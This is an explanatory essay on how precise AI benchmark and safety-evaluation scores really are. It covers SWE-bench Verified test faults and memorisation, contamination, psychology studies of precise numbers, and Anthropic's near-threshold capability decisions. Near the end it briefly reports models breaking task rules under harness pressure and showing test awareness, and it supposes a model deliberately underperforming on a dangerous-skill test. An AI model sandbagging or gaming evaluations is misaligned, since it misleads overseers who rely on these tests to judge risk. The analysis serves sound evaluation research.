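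OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark that February. It had audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve reliably in 64 runs, with at least six engineers examining each one. The engineers found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). The most common fault was a test that required details the task never mentioned. In one case, the tests required a function named "get_annotation", so a working fix that used any other name failed.

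Those 82 tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark. If they were all impossible, the highest honest score would be 83.6%, and the best published score at the time was 80.9%. Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* mentions an earlier estimate that 5% to 10% of the tasks had errors, which would put the maximum between 90% and 95%, several points higher.

Models can score above the ceiling because some of the 82 tasks may be extremely difficult rather than impossible. Models have also exceeded it by relying on memory. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. On one of them, the model's written reasoning mentioned a parameter that the hidden tests required but the task description didn't ask for, and correctly linked it to a particular version of the software.

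OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. For some tasks, each model could reproduce the original fix or details of the task word for word.

In the six months before the announcement, the best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9%, a gain of 30 tasks. That is about as many as the 31 nearly impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved, so the gain could have come from memory, though this doesn't prove that it did. Faulty tests lower a score on this benchmark and memorised fixes raise it, but a reader can't tell from "80.9%" how large either effect is.

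### Does contamination cancel out in comparisons?

People mostly use benchmarks to compare models, and most models have trained on much the same internet data, so contamination might raise all their scores without changing their ranking.

Xiao and Cheng offer good evidence for this. They compared how 47 public models ranked on the original questions from four benchmarks and on reworded versions. The correlation between the rankings was 0.997, where 1 means identical, and no model moved more than three places. Their method also detected a real leak, as one model that researchers had deliberately trained on GSM8K's test questions fell 17 places when the wording changed.

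However, the models in that study are from the generation of Llama 3 and Qwen1.5. The method also misses models trained on reworded questions, which Spiesberger and colleagues found to be common in Olmo's data. The smallest advantage the method could reliably detect was 3.4 to 5.0 points, depending on the benchmark. So the study supports the general order of a leaderboard, but not the order of two adjacent models whose scores differ by a point.

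A leak can shrink the difference between models' scores even if it is the same for every model. When two models both get all the leaked questions right, the difference is (1 − c)(p₁ − p₂), where c is the share of questions leaked and p₁ and p₂ are the models' clean scores. With a quarter of the questions leaked, clean scores of 0.80 and 0.70 become 0.850 and 0.775. The better model still leads, but by 0.075 instead of 0.10.

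The ranking of two models can change when one has seen more of the test than the other. Suppose a model would score 0.80 without leaked questions but scores 0.850 with them, while a rival that has seen none scores 0.83. On 10,000 questions, the difference of 0.02 is almost four standard errors, so the weaker model would appear significantly better. ERNIE and DeepSeek's base model differed by more than this in how many questions they recited.

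Errors in the test questions do not cancel out when a developer compares one model with a fixed threshold. Leaked questions make a model look more capable than it is, so they may cause a false alarm in a test for a dangerous skill. In a test of refusals, they can make a model look safer than it is if it has learned to refuse those particular prompts. A faulty answer key in a test for a dangerous skill also makes a capable model look safer than it is. If the rule-out threshold is 0.85 and 16% of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score 0.84, and the developer would conclude that it lacked the skill.

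## Experiments on readers: what people infer from extra digits

The last digit of 0.850 can do harm only if readers pay attention to it, even if there is little evidence for it. Psychologists have tested what people infer from a number's digits, but mostly with prices, distances and waiting times rather than test scores.

### Precise numbers sound confident

Alexandra Jerez-Fernandez, Ashley Angulo and Daniel Oppenheimer had 187 undergraduates read other people's answers to ten questions and judge how confident each person was. Some answers were as precise as 20.85 miles, and others were whole numbers, such as 21 miles, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me*. The students judged people who gave more digits to be more confident.

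The researchers then tested whether this affects whose advice people want. InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence* (2013) describes a game in which 163 paid participants guessed the prices of items. They saw suggestions from an audience, such as $60 or $63, and chose which audience members would advise them in later rounds. They preferred audience members who gave unrounded prices.

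Preferring numbers with more digits is sensible when the numbers are people's own estimates. Welsh, Navarro and Begg found that estimates with more significant figures tend to be more accurate, and that the number of figures adds information beyond people's stated confidence. But software usually sets the number of decimals in a benchmark score, whatever the size of the test, so the same preference could mislead people who read these scores.

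### How much narrower the range becomes

Zhang and Schwarz (2012), in *How and Why 1 Year Differs from 365 Days*, measured the range that people imagine around a number. They asked 267 people on a university campus to suppose that a dealership had estimated how long a car repair would take, and to give the shortest and longest time they might wait. Another 90 students marked the earliest and latest likely end of a construction project on a calendar. Each person saw only one wording of the estimate. The table compares their average ranges with the implied interval of each estimate.

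| Wording | Implied interval (from rounding) | Range participants gave |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 365 days | 140 days |
| 12 months | about 30 days | 105 days |
| 52 weeks | 7 days | 84 days |
| 1 month | about 30 days | 24.8 days |
| 30 days | 1 day | 20.6 days |
| 31 days | 1 day | 20.3 days |

Participants gave narrower ranges for finer units, but the effect was much weaker than the rounding rule implies. Under that rule, "52 weeks" implies an interval 52 times narrower than "1 year" does, but participants' range was only 40% narrower. Their range for "30 days" was 17% narrower than for "1 month". If decimal places have a similar effect, the zero in 0.850 would make a reader somewhat more certain, but far less than ten times more certain. Readers who know little about benchmarks may rely more on the digits than these participants relied on the units, since most people already know that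 repairs and construction projects run late.

Even a modest effect can change decisions. Zhang and Schwarz asked 84 people to choose a GPS device for a 90-minute hike. The cheaper device had a battery life of up to two hours, and the more expensive one up to three. When the descriptions used hours, 26% chose the cheaper device, compared with 57% when they used minutes.

### Why round numbers sound approximate

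Zhang and Schwarz explain their results with the philosopher Paul Grice's theory of conversation. Listeners expect speakers to be truthful and to give as much detail as is useful, but no more than they can support. A friend who promises to arrive "in 2 hours" can be half an hour late without misleading anyone. If she says "115 minutes", listeners assume she has a reason for being so exact.

The linguist Manfred Krifka adds that roundness depends on the scale people have in mind. *Round Numbers Can Sharpen Cognition* (Nguyen, Hofman and Goldstein, 2022) illustrates this with clock times, where 2:45 can be rounder than 2:40 because people often count time in quarters of an hour. A number that fits a coarse scale may be approximate, but one that fits only a fine scale is probably meant exactly.

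Other experiments support this account. In *The intentions of information sources can affect what information people think*, participants were more likely to call a wrong number false if it was unrounded. *Imprecise personae* reports that people interpret the same number more exactly when the speaker seems "nerdy" than when they seem relaxed. Readers may therefore take the numbers in an AI developer's technical report quite literally.

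If Grice's theory explains the effect, the effect should weaken when the speaker is unlikely to know the exact figure. Zhang and Schwarz told 128 people that a new car would come out in "2 years" or "104 weeks", and asked how long any delay would last. When the source was the company's chief research officer, the average answers were 17.6 months for "2 years" and 9.6 months for "104 weeks". When the source was a rumour from a fan website, the averages were 17.4 and 13.8 months, a difference that chance could easily explain. The difference in the wording's effect between the two sources was only marginally significant for estimated delays, but it was clearer when participants rated the chance of an on-time launch.

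### When a computer chooses the digits

Zhang and Schwarz (2013), in *The power of precise numbers*, tested whether people still draw conclusions from digits that a computer produced. They told 112 online participants that a DVD drive sold for $30 or $29.75 and asked what the retailer had paid for it. When the price came from a retailer, the average guess was $8.20 below the round price but only $4.70 below the precise one. When a program appeared to calculate the price as an average from three shops, the average guess was $7.60 below the round price and $8.10 below the precise one, and the difference was not significant.

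Based on this result, readers who know that software chose the decimals might ignore them. But only about 28 people answered each version of the question, and research on AI recommendations suggests the opposite. In five studies reported in *When do you trust AI?* (Kim, Giroux and Lee, 2021), consumers rated information from an AI more highly, and were more willing to act on it, when its numbers were precise. The size of this effect depended on how accurate the information was. The results may differ because people think of an AI as a speaker and a price calculator as a tool. A benchmark score has elements of both, since a program formats it but a company decides to publish it.

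Another experiment by Zhang and Schwarz used a ranked list of 110 basketball players, similar to a leaderboard. Participants read that the player ranked fifth made either 50% or 50.2% of his shots, then guessed the percentage for another player. For the player ranked eighth, the average guess was 41.0% after "50%" and 47.3% after "50.2%". For the player ranked 108th, the extra digit had no significant effect. People seem to have inferred from the decimal that players near the top were close together. The size of the effect is uncertain because the analysis included only 95 people, but readers are also likely to compare neighbours on AI leaderboards.

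### Experts reading tables

When every entry in a table has three decimals, nobody chose that number of decimals to suit a particular score. Grice's theory therefore predicts that readers will not take the decimals as a sign of certainty, and experts who know the software have even more reason not to.

Printing every score in a table to three decimals only partly protects readers from reading too much into the last digit. An expert who knows that the format is automatic may still rank 0.850 above 0.847. And when someone copies 0.850 into a summary or a news story, readers no longer see the other three-decimal scores, so the zero may look deliberate.

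No experiment seems to have tested how experts read such tables. The participants in these studies were mostly students, passers-by on a campus and paid online volunteers. Astier and Wolak showed that economists print many digits that their data do not support, but that isn't evidence of how experts read numbers.

### Decimals in medical risks

Extra digits can also make a number less believable. Witteman, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2011), in *Risk Estimates From an Online Risk Calculator Are More Believable*, showed 3,422 US adults a made-up estimate of their lifetime risk of kidney cancer. Some saw 2%, and others saw a nearby figure with up to three decimals, such as 2.1%, 2.13% or 2.133%. The estimate was rated highly believable by 52% of those who saw the whole number and 42% of those who saw three decimals. Their average ratings were 4.35 and 4.19 on a six-point scale, a difference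 of about 0.13 standard deviations.

Each participant then compared two estimates with different numbers of decimals. Most (62%) called them equally precise, 25% said the one with more decimals was more precise, and 13% said the one with fewer was. This suggests that many people don't apply the significant-figures convention even when they see both numbers together. Those who saw a difference tended to call the longer number more scientific and more accurate, but slightly less believable.

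Witteman and colleagues suggest that whole numbers are more believable because they are easier to understand. Another explanation comes from a principle discussed in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, that people lose credibility when they give an exact prediction for something nobody can calculate. For example, a short questionnaire probably can't determine a cancer risk as precisely as 2.133%. But a computer can calculate a test score to three decimals, so readers may have less reason to be suspicious of the extra digits.

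Short numbers are also easier to remember. About ten minutes after seeing an estimate, 93% of participants could repeat it exactly if it had no decimals, but only 43% could if it had three. Nguyen and colleagues gave 1,300 people news extracts containing either exact numbers, such as 41,282, or rounded ones, such as 40,000. Those who saw the rounded numbers were over 20 percentage points more likely to recall a figure within 10% of the exact one.

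### What nobody has tested: 0.85 against 0.850

No experiment seems to have varied the digits or error bars of an AI benchmark score, or compared a decimal with and without a trailing zero. Research on trust in AI has looked at related questions. For example, *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) is about AI systems whose stated confidence doesn't match their accuracy.

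In most of these experiments, the longer number was also less round, so the results are hard to apply to trailing zeros. *The Power and Peril of Precise vs. Round Health Message Interventions* classifies 80.00% as round and 81.27% as precise. If readers also see 80.00% as round, the zero in 0.850 might have little effect.

Zeros at the end of a whole number can make it look rounded. Nguyen and colleagues recount that surveyors who measured Mount Everest at exactly 29,000 feet reported 29,002 so that nobody would think they had rounded.

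The car-repair experiment suggests the opposite for 0.850. Participants gave almost the same range for "30 days" as for "31 days", and a wider one for "1 month", so the range depended on the unit rather than on whether the number ended in zero. If a third decimal works like a finer unit, people will read 0.850 much as they read 0.851. But an extra zero is easier to miss than a change from months to days.

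### Stating the uncertainty openly

Printing an interval next to a score would show readers how uncertain the score is, which the digits alone cannot do, but developers may worry that it makes their results look weak. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, ran four online experiments with 4,249 people in total. Some participants read a plain statistic, such as the number of unemployed people in the UK. Others also saw a numerical range, or a sentence saying that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. The table shows the average effects across the experiments, in standard deviations.

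| Added to the number | Trust in the number | Trust in its source |
|---|---|---|
| A numerical range | −0.15 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| A sentence without numbers | −0.55 | −0.21 |

The researchers also ran a test on the BBC News website with 1,531 readers of an article about unemployment. One version said the rate had risen from 3.8% to "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". People who read this version thought the figure was slightly less certain than did those who saw only 3.9%, but they trusted it about as much. The reported rise of 0.1 percentage points was smaller than the uncertainty on either side of the new figure. The gap between two AI models' scores is often smaller than the uncertainty in those scores, too.

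*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) later reported similar results from a survey of 10,519 people in 12 countries about a COVID-19 statistic. Adding a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and adding a vague sentence lowered it by 0.26. Only the vague sentence significantly reduced trust in the source.

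Trust ratings may not predict what people do, so Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, paid people for accurate predictions, mostly about sports results. Across 12 studies, 17,615 participants could follow advice that usually came from a statistical model. In all but one study, people followed it more when it came with a confidence interval, although the difference was not always significant.

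Developers therefore seem to risk little by publishing intervals. A small loss of trust in the number would be appropriate, since readers should rely less on an uncertain number.

Readers may not take in what an interval means, which is a harder problem. In one of the experiments by van der Bles and colleagues, changing the size of the stated uncertainty did not significantly affect how uncertain people thought the number was. In a second study by Kerr and colleagues, with 2,309 people in the UK, participants who read that there were 555 deaths a day "(range between 439 and 698)" found the figure no more uncertain than those who read only "555". Ranges may reduce trust so little partly because some readers overlook them.

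### An experiment that would settle the question

Researchers could show each participant one of three scores, 0.85, 0.850 or 0.851, for a model that took a 1,000-question test of a dangerous skill. The score would appear either alone in a sentence or in a table where every entry has the same number of decimals. Half the participants would also see the 95% interval, 0.83 to 0.87.

Participants would then give the range they expect for the model's score on thousands of similar questions. If the range is narrower for 0.850 than for 0.85, participants take the zero as a sign of certainty. If the range is the same for 0.850 and 0.851, they treat the zero like any other digit. Comparing participants' ranges with the calculated interval would show whether they are too certain.

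Participants would also decide whether to accept that the model lacks the skill or ask for more testing. With a rule-out threshold of 0.86, all three scores are low enough to rule out the skill, but the interval extends above the threshold. If more participants accept that the model lacks the skill after seeing 0.850 than after seeing 0.85, the extra zero affects safety judgements.

If the effect is as small as the drop in believability that Witteman and colleagues measured, a study would need about 930 people for each score to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If the effect is as large as the difference between days and months in the car-repair experiment, about 160 for each score would be enough. Recruiting either number is feasible among the general public but difficult among AI evaluators or government officials. Each expert could instead judge many models, some with scores given to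 two decimals and some to three, in separate sessions so that the purpose is less obvious.

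## Safety decisions: cases where a score fell close to a threshold

In November 2025, Anthropic tested whether its model Claude Opus 4.5 could do the job of a junior AI researcher. The model scored 0.604 on one set of research tasks, where the rule-out threshold was 0.6. Rounded to two decimals, the score equals the threshold.

### 0.604 against 0.6

Anthropic's safety policy at the time defined a capability level called AI R&D-4, which a model reached if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher. For such a model, the policy required strong security against theft, which the company already had, and a written argument that the model was unlikely to cause serious harm by pursuing goals of its own.

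Anthropic built the test from scaled-down versions of its staff's research projects and from training exercises in alignment research. Every task allows partial credit, and the final score is an average that gives more weight to well-made tasks covering important skills. A score below 0.6 is strong evidence that a model has not reached AI R&D-4, while a higher score means only that the company must look more closely. Anthropic calls the line between weak and strong performance on these tasks subjective.

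The company's description of the test gives no interval, number of tasks or number of runs, so readers can't calculate the standard error. Unequal weights also make the standard error larger than the number of tasks suggests. If the weights add up to 1 and the tasks are equally noisy, then

effective number of tasks = 1 / (w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²)

For example, if five of a test's 20 tasks split 60% of the weight equally and the other 15 split the rest equally, the test is only about as precise as one with 12 equally weighted tasks.

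A score of 0.604 would be good evidence of a true average above 0.6 only if the standard error were about 0.0024 or less. If the task scores had a standard deviation of 0.3, a standard error that small would take about 15,000 equally weighted tasks. The third decimal therefore can't show which side of the threshold the true average was on.

Anthropic also gave the model 45 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that would take a software engineer more than an hour. The threshold was a pass rate above 50%, averaged over ten trials, and the model solved 21 tasks, or 46.7%. If we treat this as a single run, the 95% interval is 0.33 to 0.61. Ten trials would narrow the interval, but they can't remove the uncertainty from having only 45 tasks.

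Two more solved tasks would have put the model above 50%, but that would have changed little. The coding threshold was for a lower level of ability, software tasks that take two to eight hours. Two months earlier, Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* had already described the company's models as arguably at that level, and the company had put the matching security in place.

### How Anthropic decided

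Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.5 had not reached AI R&D-4. Since the model had roughly reached the thresholds on the automated tests, the company also relied on staff's impressions and on a survey of 18 technical employees, most of them among the 30 heaviest internal users of its coding tool. Each spent more than two hours trying the model on their own research. None believed it could fully automate a junior researcher's job, although two called it a near-complete replacement, with caveats. The median estimate of the productivity gain was 100%, or twice as much work, while the survey's threshold was three times as much.

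One internal team wrote up the results and another criticised the write-up. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then made the final decision.

Eighteen people is a small sample, even when they all agree. Up to about 15% of similar staff might have disagreed, according to the calculation for perfect scores. Colleagues may also share blind spots, which a larger survey of the same company would not fix. But the survey asked about the whole job, including weeks of work with other people, whereas the automated tasks cover only short pieces of it.

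Anthropic also took some reassurance from the narrow margin, saying the model had "just barely reached" its thresholds. That is a fair description of 0.604, but it doesn't fit some of the company's other research tests. The model's best speed-up on one task was 252 times, against a threshold of 100, and it reached 16.5 times on another, against a threshold of 4.

### The same test over nine months

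Anthropic has published scores on these research tasks for seven models:

| Model | Date of system card | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | May 2025 | 0.440 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 0.355 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 0.365 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | September 2025 | 0.403 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | September 2025 | 0.507 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 0.514 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 0.604 |
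| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 0.6124 |

Sonnet 4 appears twice, and its second score is 0.038 higher than its first, almost ten times the margin by which Opus 4.5 passed the threshold. The September card gives the new score without explaining the increase. In May, Anthropic had suggested that the newer models might have done worse than Sonnet 3.7 partly because it had tuned the prompts mainly for that model. Better prompts could therefore explain the increase, but so could run-to-run variation.

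The score for Opus 4.6 has a fourth decimal. If the task scores had a standard deviation of 0.3, Astier and Wolak's test would require about 24 million tasks to justify that decimal.

Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6 solved an average of 21.24 of the 45 coding tasks, against a threshold of 22.5 averaged over ten trials. An average over ten trials would be a multiple of 0.1, so 21.24 can't have come from ten trials. A total of 531 tasks solved across 25 trials would give exactly 21.24, and Anthropic reports using 25 trials for its main SWE-bench results. The extra decimal suggests that Anthropic ran more trials than its rule required.

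### A real 0.850, and other close results

Sonnet 4.5's system card reports a score of 0.850, against a threshold of 0.900. The task was to write software that helps a weaker model do better on a text-based problem. All the best scores that Anthropic has published for this task, such as 0.425, 0.675 and 0.975, are multiples of 0.025. The scores probably move in steps of that size, which take three decimals to write, so the zero in 0.850 doesn't indicate how reliable the score is.

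The 0.850 is also the best of several attempts, and whether a model passes can depend on whether its best or average score is used. Opus 4.5's best score on the task was 0.975, which is above the threshold, but its average was below it.

On a forecasting task, rounding left it unclear whether Sonnet 4.5 had reached the threshold, which was a human expert's error of 5.3. Lower is better, and the model's best run had an error of 5.30. In the text of the model's system card, Anthropic says this just met the threshold, but a caption says the model "approached" it. The rounded figure 5.30 could be anything from 5.295 to 5.305, and 5.3 could be anything from 5.25 to 5.35.

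More decimal places would show which number was smaller, but not whether the model could repeat the result. Sonnet 4.5's error of 5.30 may have been partly luck, since the best runs of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 had higher errors, 5.71 and 5.86.

In a biosecurity trial, experts with doctorates planned how to reconstruct a virus, with or without help from Opus 4.5. Anthropic had decided beforehand that more than doubling the average score would be an important warning sign. The assisted group averaged 0.668, 1.97 times the unassisted group's average. The unassisted group must therefore have averaged about 0.339, and if it had averaged 0.333, the ratio would have passed 2. Anthropic considers this threshold very cautious, because a single critical error would probably ruin a plan and the assisted plans averaged 5.8 critical errors.

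Anthropic reported a score on another biology test with an extra decimal place but without its earlier margin of error. Its *System Card Addendum* (2025) gives Opus 4.1's score on creative biology questions as 0.48 ± 0.09. Three months later, the card for Opus 4.5 gives the same score as 0.488 and describes the new model's 0.524 as a slight increase. That increase, 0.036, is less than half the earlier margin of error. Anthropic does not treat this test as strong evidence for ruling anything out, so the omission probably did no harm.

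### How often a threshold gives the wrong answer

Suppose a model's true score on a dangerous skill is 0.62, the rule-out threshold is 0.6, and the standard error is 0.03. The threshold is two-thirds of a standard error below the true score. If measured scores are normally distributed around the true score, about one test in four would give a score below 0.6 and wrongly clear the model.

A more cautious rule compares the threshold with the upper confidence limit instead of the score. With a one-sided 95% limit, the developer clears the model only if

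score + 1.645 × standard error < 0.6

With a standard error of 0.03, the score has to be below about 0.55. The table shows how often each rule would clear a model.

| True score | Cleared if the score is below 0.6 | Cleared if the upper limit is below 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | Over 99.9% | 95% |
| 0.55 | 95% | 51% |
| 0.58 | 75% | 16% |
| 0.60 | 50% | 5% |
| 0.62 | 25% | 1% |
| 0.65 | 5% | Under 0.1% |

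The cautious rule leads to far fewer dangerous mistakes but many more false alarms. It would not clear a model with a true score of 0.58 in five tests out of six. A larger test reduces both kinds of error. To give a model with a true score of 0.57 an 80% chance of passing the cautious rule, a developer would need a standard error of about 0.012, which requires about six times as many tasks.

One objection to the cautious rule is that the threshold may already include a safety margin, in which case subtracting another for chance would add a second layer of caution. Anthropic calls 0.6 conservative, which presumably means that a model would have to score well above it to be a real concern. But this margin is hard to check, because nobody outside the company knows how large it is or whether it allows for chance.

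Rounding the score before comparing it can also change the outcome. The effect depends on whether a score equal to the threshold counts as passing, as this table shows for the model with a true score of 0.62:

| Score rounded to | Wrongly cleared if the rule is "below 0.6" | Wrongly cleared if the rule is "0.6 or below" |
|---|---|---|
| Three decimals | 25% | 26% |
| Two decimals | 20% | 31% |
| One decimal | 1% | 84% |

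Rounding to one decimal turns every score from 0.55 to 0.65 into 0.6, so the result of a comparison depends almost entirely on how ties are treated. The treatment of ties hardly matters with three decimals, so the extra digits are worth keeping until after the comparison, even though they are mostly noise.

Rounding Opus 4.5's score to 0.60 would not have changed the outcome, because Anthropic's rule clears only scores below 0.6. Repeating the test might have changed it. If the model's true score were 0.604 and the standard error 0.03, about 45% of repeats would fall below the threshold.

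### Small differences between failure rates

Developers also compare a new model's failure rate with an old one's. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took users' conversations with GPT-5.5, had the new model rewrite the last reply, and checked the results for violations with an automatic grader. It forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and that disallowed responses about mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%.

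These rates are rounded too coarsely to show the size of either change. The rise could be anything from 18% to 67%, and the fall could be anything from zero to 57%. OpenAI describes both changes as about 40%. It must have used unrounded rates, because going from 0.03 to 0.02 is a fall of a third. OpenAI avoids this problem in its chart by giving rates per 100,000 replies, such as 8.6 for harassment.

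OpenAI checked the changes with Fisher's exact test, which takes the total number of violations as fixed and gives the probability that chance would divide them at least this unevenly between two equally safe models. OpenAI counted a change as significant if that probability was below 10%. For example, if each model had given 100,000 replies, the printed rates for sexual content would mean 50 violations against 70. The probability would then be about 8%, which is significant at OpenAI's 10% threshold but not at the more common 5% threshold.

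OpenAI did not correct for testing many categories at once. If ten independent categories had not changed, the chance of at least one false alarm could be as high as 65%. Skipping the correction is reasonable for a safety check, because a false alarm leads to some extra investigation, while a correction would make it easier to miss a real decline. It is harder to justify for improvements, so the apparent improvement in mental health responses deserves more doubt than the apparent decline in the other category.

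The forecasts also depend on how realistic the simulation is. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 and compared the results with the model's real record, the typical error was a factor of 1.2, and errors were larger for rarer violations. Part of this error should cancel out when both models go through the same simulation.

OpenAI decided that the rise did not materially change the model's overall risk. The rise would mean about 200 more violations per million replies. Whether that is acceptable depends on how harmful those violations are, which neither the score's digits nor the significance test measures.

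A small difference between two safety scores can be hard to confirm. Suppose a new model breaks a safety rule in 3.1% of test scenarios and an old one in 3.3%. If each rate is the number of violations divided by the number of scenarios, and both models faced the same number of scenarios, there must have been at least 359. With 359, the counts would be 11 and 12, so the models could differ by a single violation. With 1,000 scenarios per model, the 95% interval for the difference would run from 1.7 points in favour of the new model to 1.3 points against it. Confirming that the new model is better would take about 60,000 scenarios per model, unless the developer compared the two models' results on each scenario. If the old model had instead broken the rule in 40% of scenarios, 100 per model would be plenty to show that the new one is better.

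### Doubts that more digits cannot settle

A test can understate what a model can do if the testers don't get its best work out of it, a problem known as weak elicitation. On a task to speed up low-level code, Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6's best speed-up was 190 times with the standard harness and 427 times with an experimental one. The company estimates that a speed-up of 200 times represents about eight hours of expert work, and 300 times about 40 hours. Changing the harness therefore moved the result from just under the eight-hour level to above the 40-hour level.

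Elicitation can also inflate a score. Anthropic's harness repeatedly prompts a model to consider whether it can do more. On two versions of the speed-up task, this often led recent models to break the rules, and Anthropic stopped treating those versions as reliable. In some of the biology tasks in Sonnet 4.5's card, models could find answers in published papers or recall them from training instead of working them out.

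How an evaluator combines attempts can matter even more. On the creative biology questions, Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.48, but scored 0.79 when Anthropic counted the best of 30 attempts at each question. Anthropic prefers the average because someone with bad intentions could not tell which of the 30 answers was right. That argument is weaker for tasks where an attacker can check the result, such as breaking into a computer.

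Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic noticed slightly more signs of this in Opus 4.1 than in Opus 4 and called it concerning, because it might make the tests less valid. A year later, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes. If a model deliberately did badly on a test of a dangerous skill, it could score 0.550 on every run. The standard error would then be tiny, and the cautious rule would wrongly clear the model.

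The tasks in an evaluation may also not represent the dangerous capability. Anthropic's research tasks are short and well defined, while AI R&D-4 concerns doing a whole job over weeks. Failing the short tasks is good evidence that a model can't do the job, but passing them is much weaker evidence that it can. Anthropic could therefore accept a score above 0.6 and still rule the capability out.

### Away from pass-or-fail thresholds

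After the close result for Opus 4.5, Anthropic promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had reached AI R&D-4. That way, it would meet the policy's requirement without having to settle borderline cases.

Three months later, Anthropic no longer used automated tests to rule out AI R&D-4 for Opus 4.6. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, which asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on its tools. At first, five of the 16 said this was likely or already possible. Anthropic contacted all five and found that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection, so it reported the result as 0 of 16. The card doesn't mention a similar follow-up with the 11 who had said no. The follow-up lowered the share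 of yes answers by 31 percentage points, and rechecking only one side's answers can bias a survey.

Anthropic called this decision "more tenuous than for any previous model". Anthropic (2026) also wrote on its policy page that ruling out the capability now required more subjective assessments than it would like.

Anthropic rewrote the policy later that month. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original version matched each capability level with required safeguards and committed the company to pause if it could not put them in place in time. The new version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is built around regular reports on overall risk instead.

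The first model under the new policy was Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026. *Section 2*, a web summary of part of its system card, describes how Anthropic put less emphasis on pass-or-fail thresholds. The model beat the top human results on all the automated research tasks, so those tests could no longer rule anything out. One of 18 surveyed staff thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Anthropic concluded that the model still could not substitute for its research staff, but it was less confident of this than it had been for any earlier model.

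One reason to keep fixed thresholds is that developers have a commercial interest in releasing their models, and a number chosen in advance makes it harder for them to explain away an unwelcome result. The 0.6 threshold helped somewhat, because Anthropic had to look for other evidence and publish its reasons after a score crossed it. Overall judgements can take account of more evidence, but they are harder for outsiders to check.

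The new policy still uses some numbers. One of its thresholds for AI research is a doubling of the pace of AI progress, and in version 3.1 Anthropic clarified that this means progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. For Mythos Preview, the company measured an acceleration of between 1.86 and 4.28 times, depending on the date it chose as the turning point. The range includes the threshold of 2, so the third significant figure in each number is of little use. Anthropic decided that the threshold had not been crossed because it attributed the gains to human research, a judgement about causes that measuring speed could not settle.

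By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that Opus 5.5 was still far from being able to replace its researchers and that its measures showed no sustained doubling due to AI. METR (2026), which tested Mythos 5.2 before its release, gave its conclusion in words: it was uncertain, but thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. Mowshowitz disputes Anthropic's own conclusion about Mythos 5.2 and automated research.

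## Reporting rules: how digits and uncertainty can be made to agree

Developers that have moved away from pass-or-fail thresholds still publish scores and must choose how many digits to print. Laboratories first work out the uncertainty of a measurement, then use it to decide how many digits to report. The same rules could be applied to an AI benchmark result of 850 right answers out of 1,000, which has a standard error of 0.0113.

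### Two rules from measurement science

The *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement*, an international handbook from a joint committee of measurement and standards organisations (JCGM, 2008), advises against "an excessive number of digits". Two significant digits are usually enough for the uncertainty, and the value should stop at the same decimal place. For example, a resistance of 10.05762 ohms with an uncertainty of 0.027 ohms is rounded to 10.058 ohms. In the benchmark example, the uncertainty becomes 0.011 and the score 0.850.

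The Particle Data Group (PDG), which compiles measurements of subatomic particles, has a more exact rule based on the first three significant digits of the error. PDG's *Review of Particle Physics* gives the rule for the lowest range: if the digits are "between 100 and 354, we round to two significant digits". From 355 to 949, the group keeps one digit, and from 950 to 999, it rounds up to 1000 and keeps two. It then rounds the value to the same number of decimal places as the error, so 0.827 ± 0.119 becomes 0.83 ± 0.12, but 0.827 ± 0.367 becomes 0.8 ± 0.4. The significant digits of 0.0113 are 113, so a benchmark result with that error is 0.850 ± 0.011.

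The cut-off at 354 keeps rounding from changing the error by more than about 13%. If the group always kept one digit, an error of 0.0149 would become 0.01, which is a third too small.

For a score of exactly 0.85 on tests of different sizes, the two rules give these results:

| Questions | Standard error | JCGM, two digits | PDG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0798 | 0.850 ± 0.080 | 0.85 ± 0.08 |
| 200 | 0.0252 | 0.850 ± 0.025 | 0.850 ± 0.025 |
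| 1,000 | 0.0113 | 0.850 ± 0.011 | 0.850 ± 0.011 |
| 10,000 | 0.0036 | 0.8500 ± 0.0036 | 0.850 ± 0.004 |

Three decimals are therefore correct for 1,000 questions, provided the uncertainty is reported next to the score. Astier and Wolak's digit test, even in its looser form, would allow only two. PTB, Germany's national metrology institute, wants laboratories to match digits to uncertainty so that the digits don't suggest less uncertainty than there is. That danger mostly disappears when readers can see the uncertainty.

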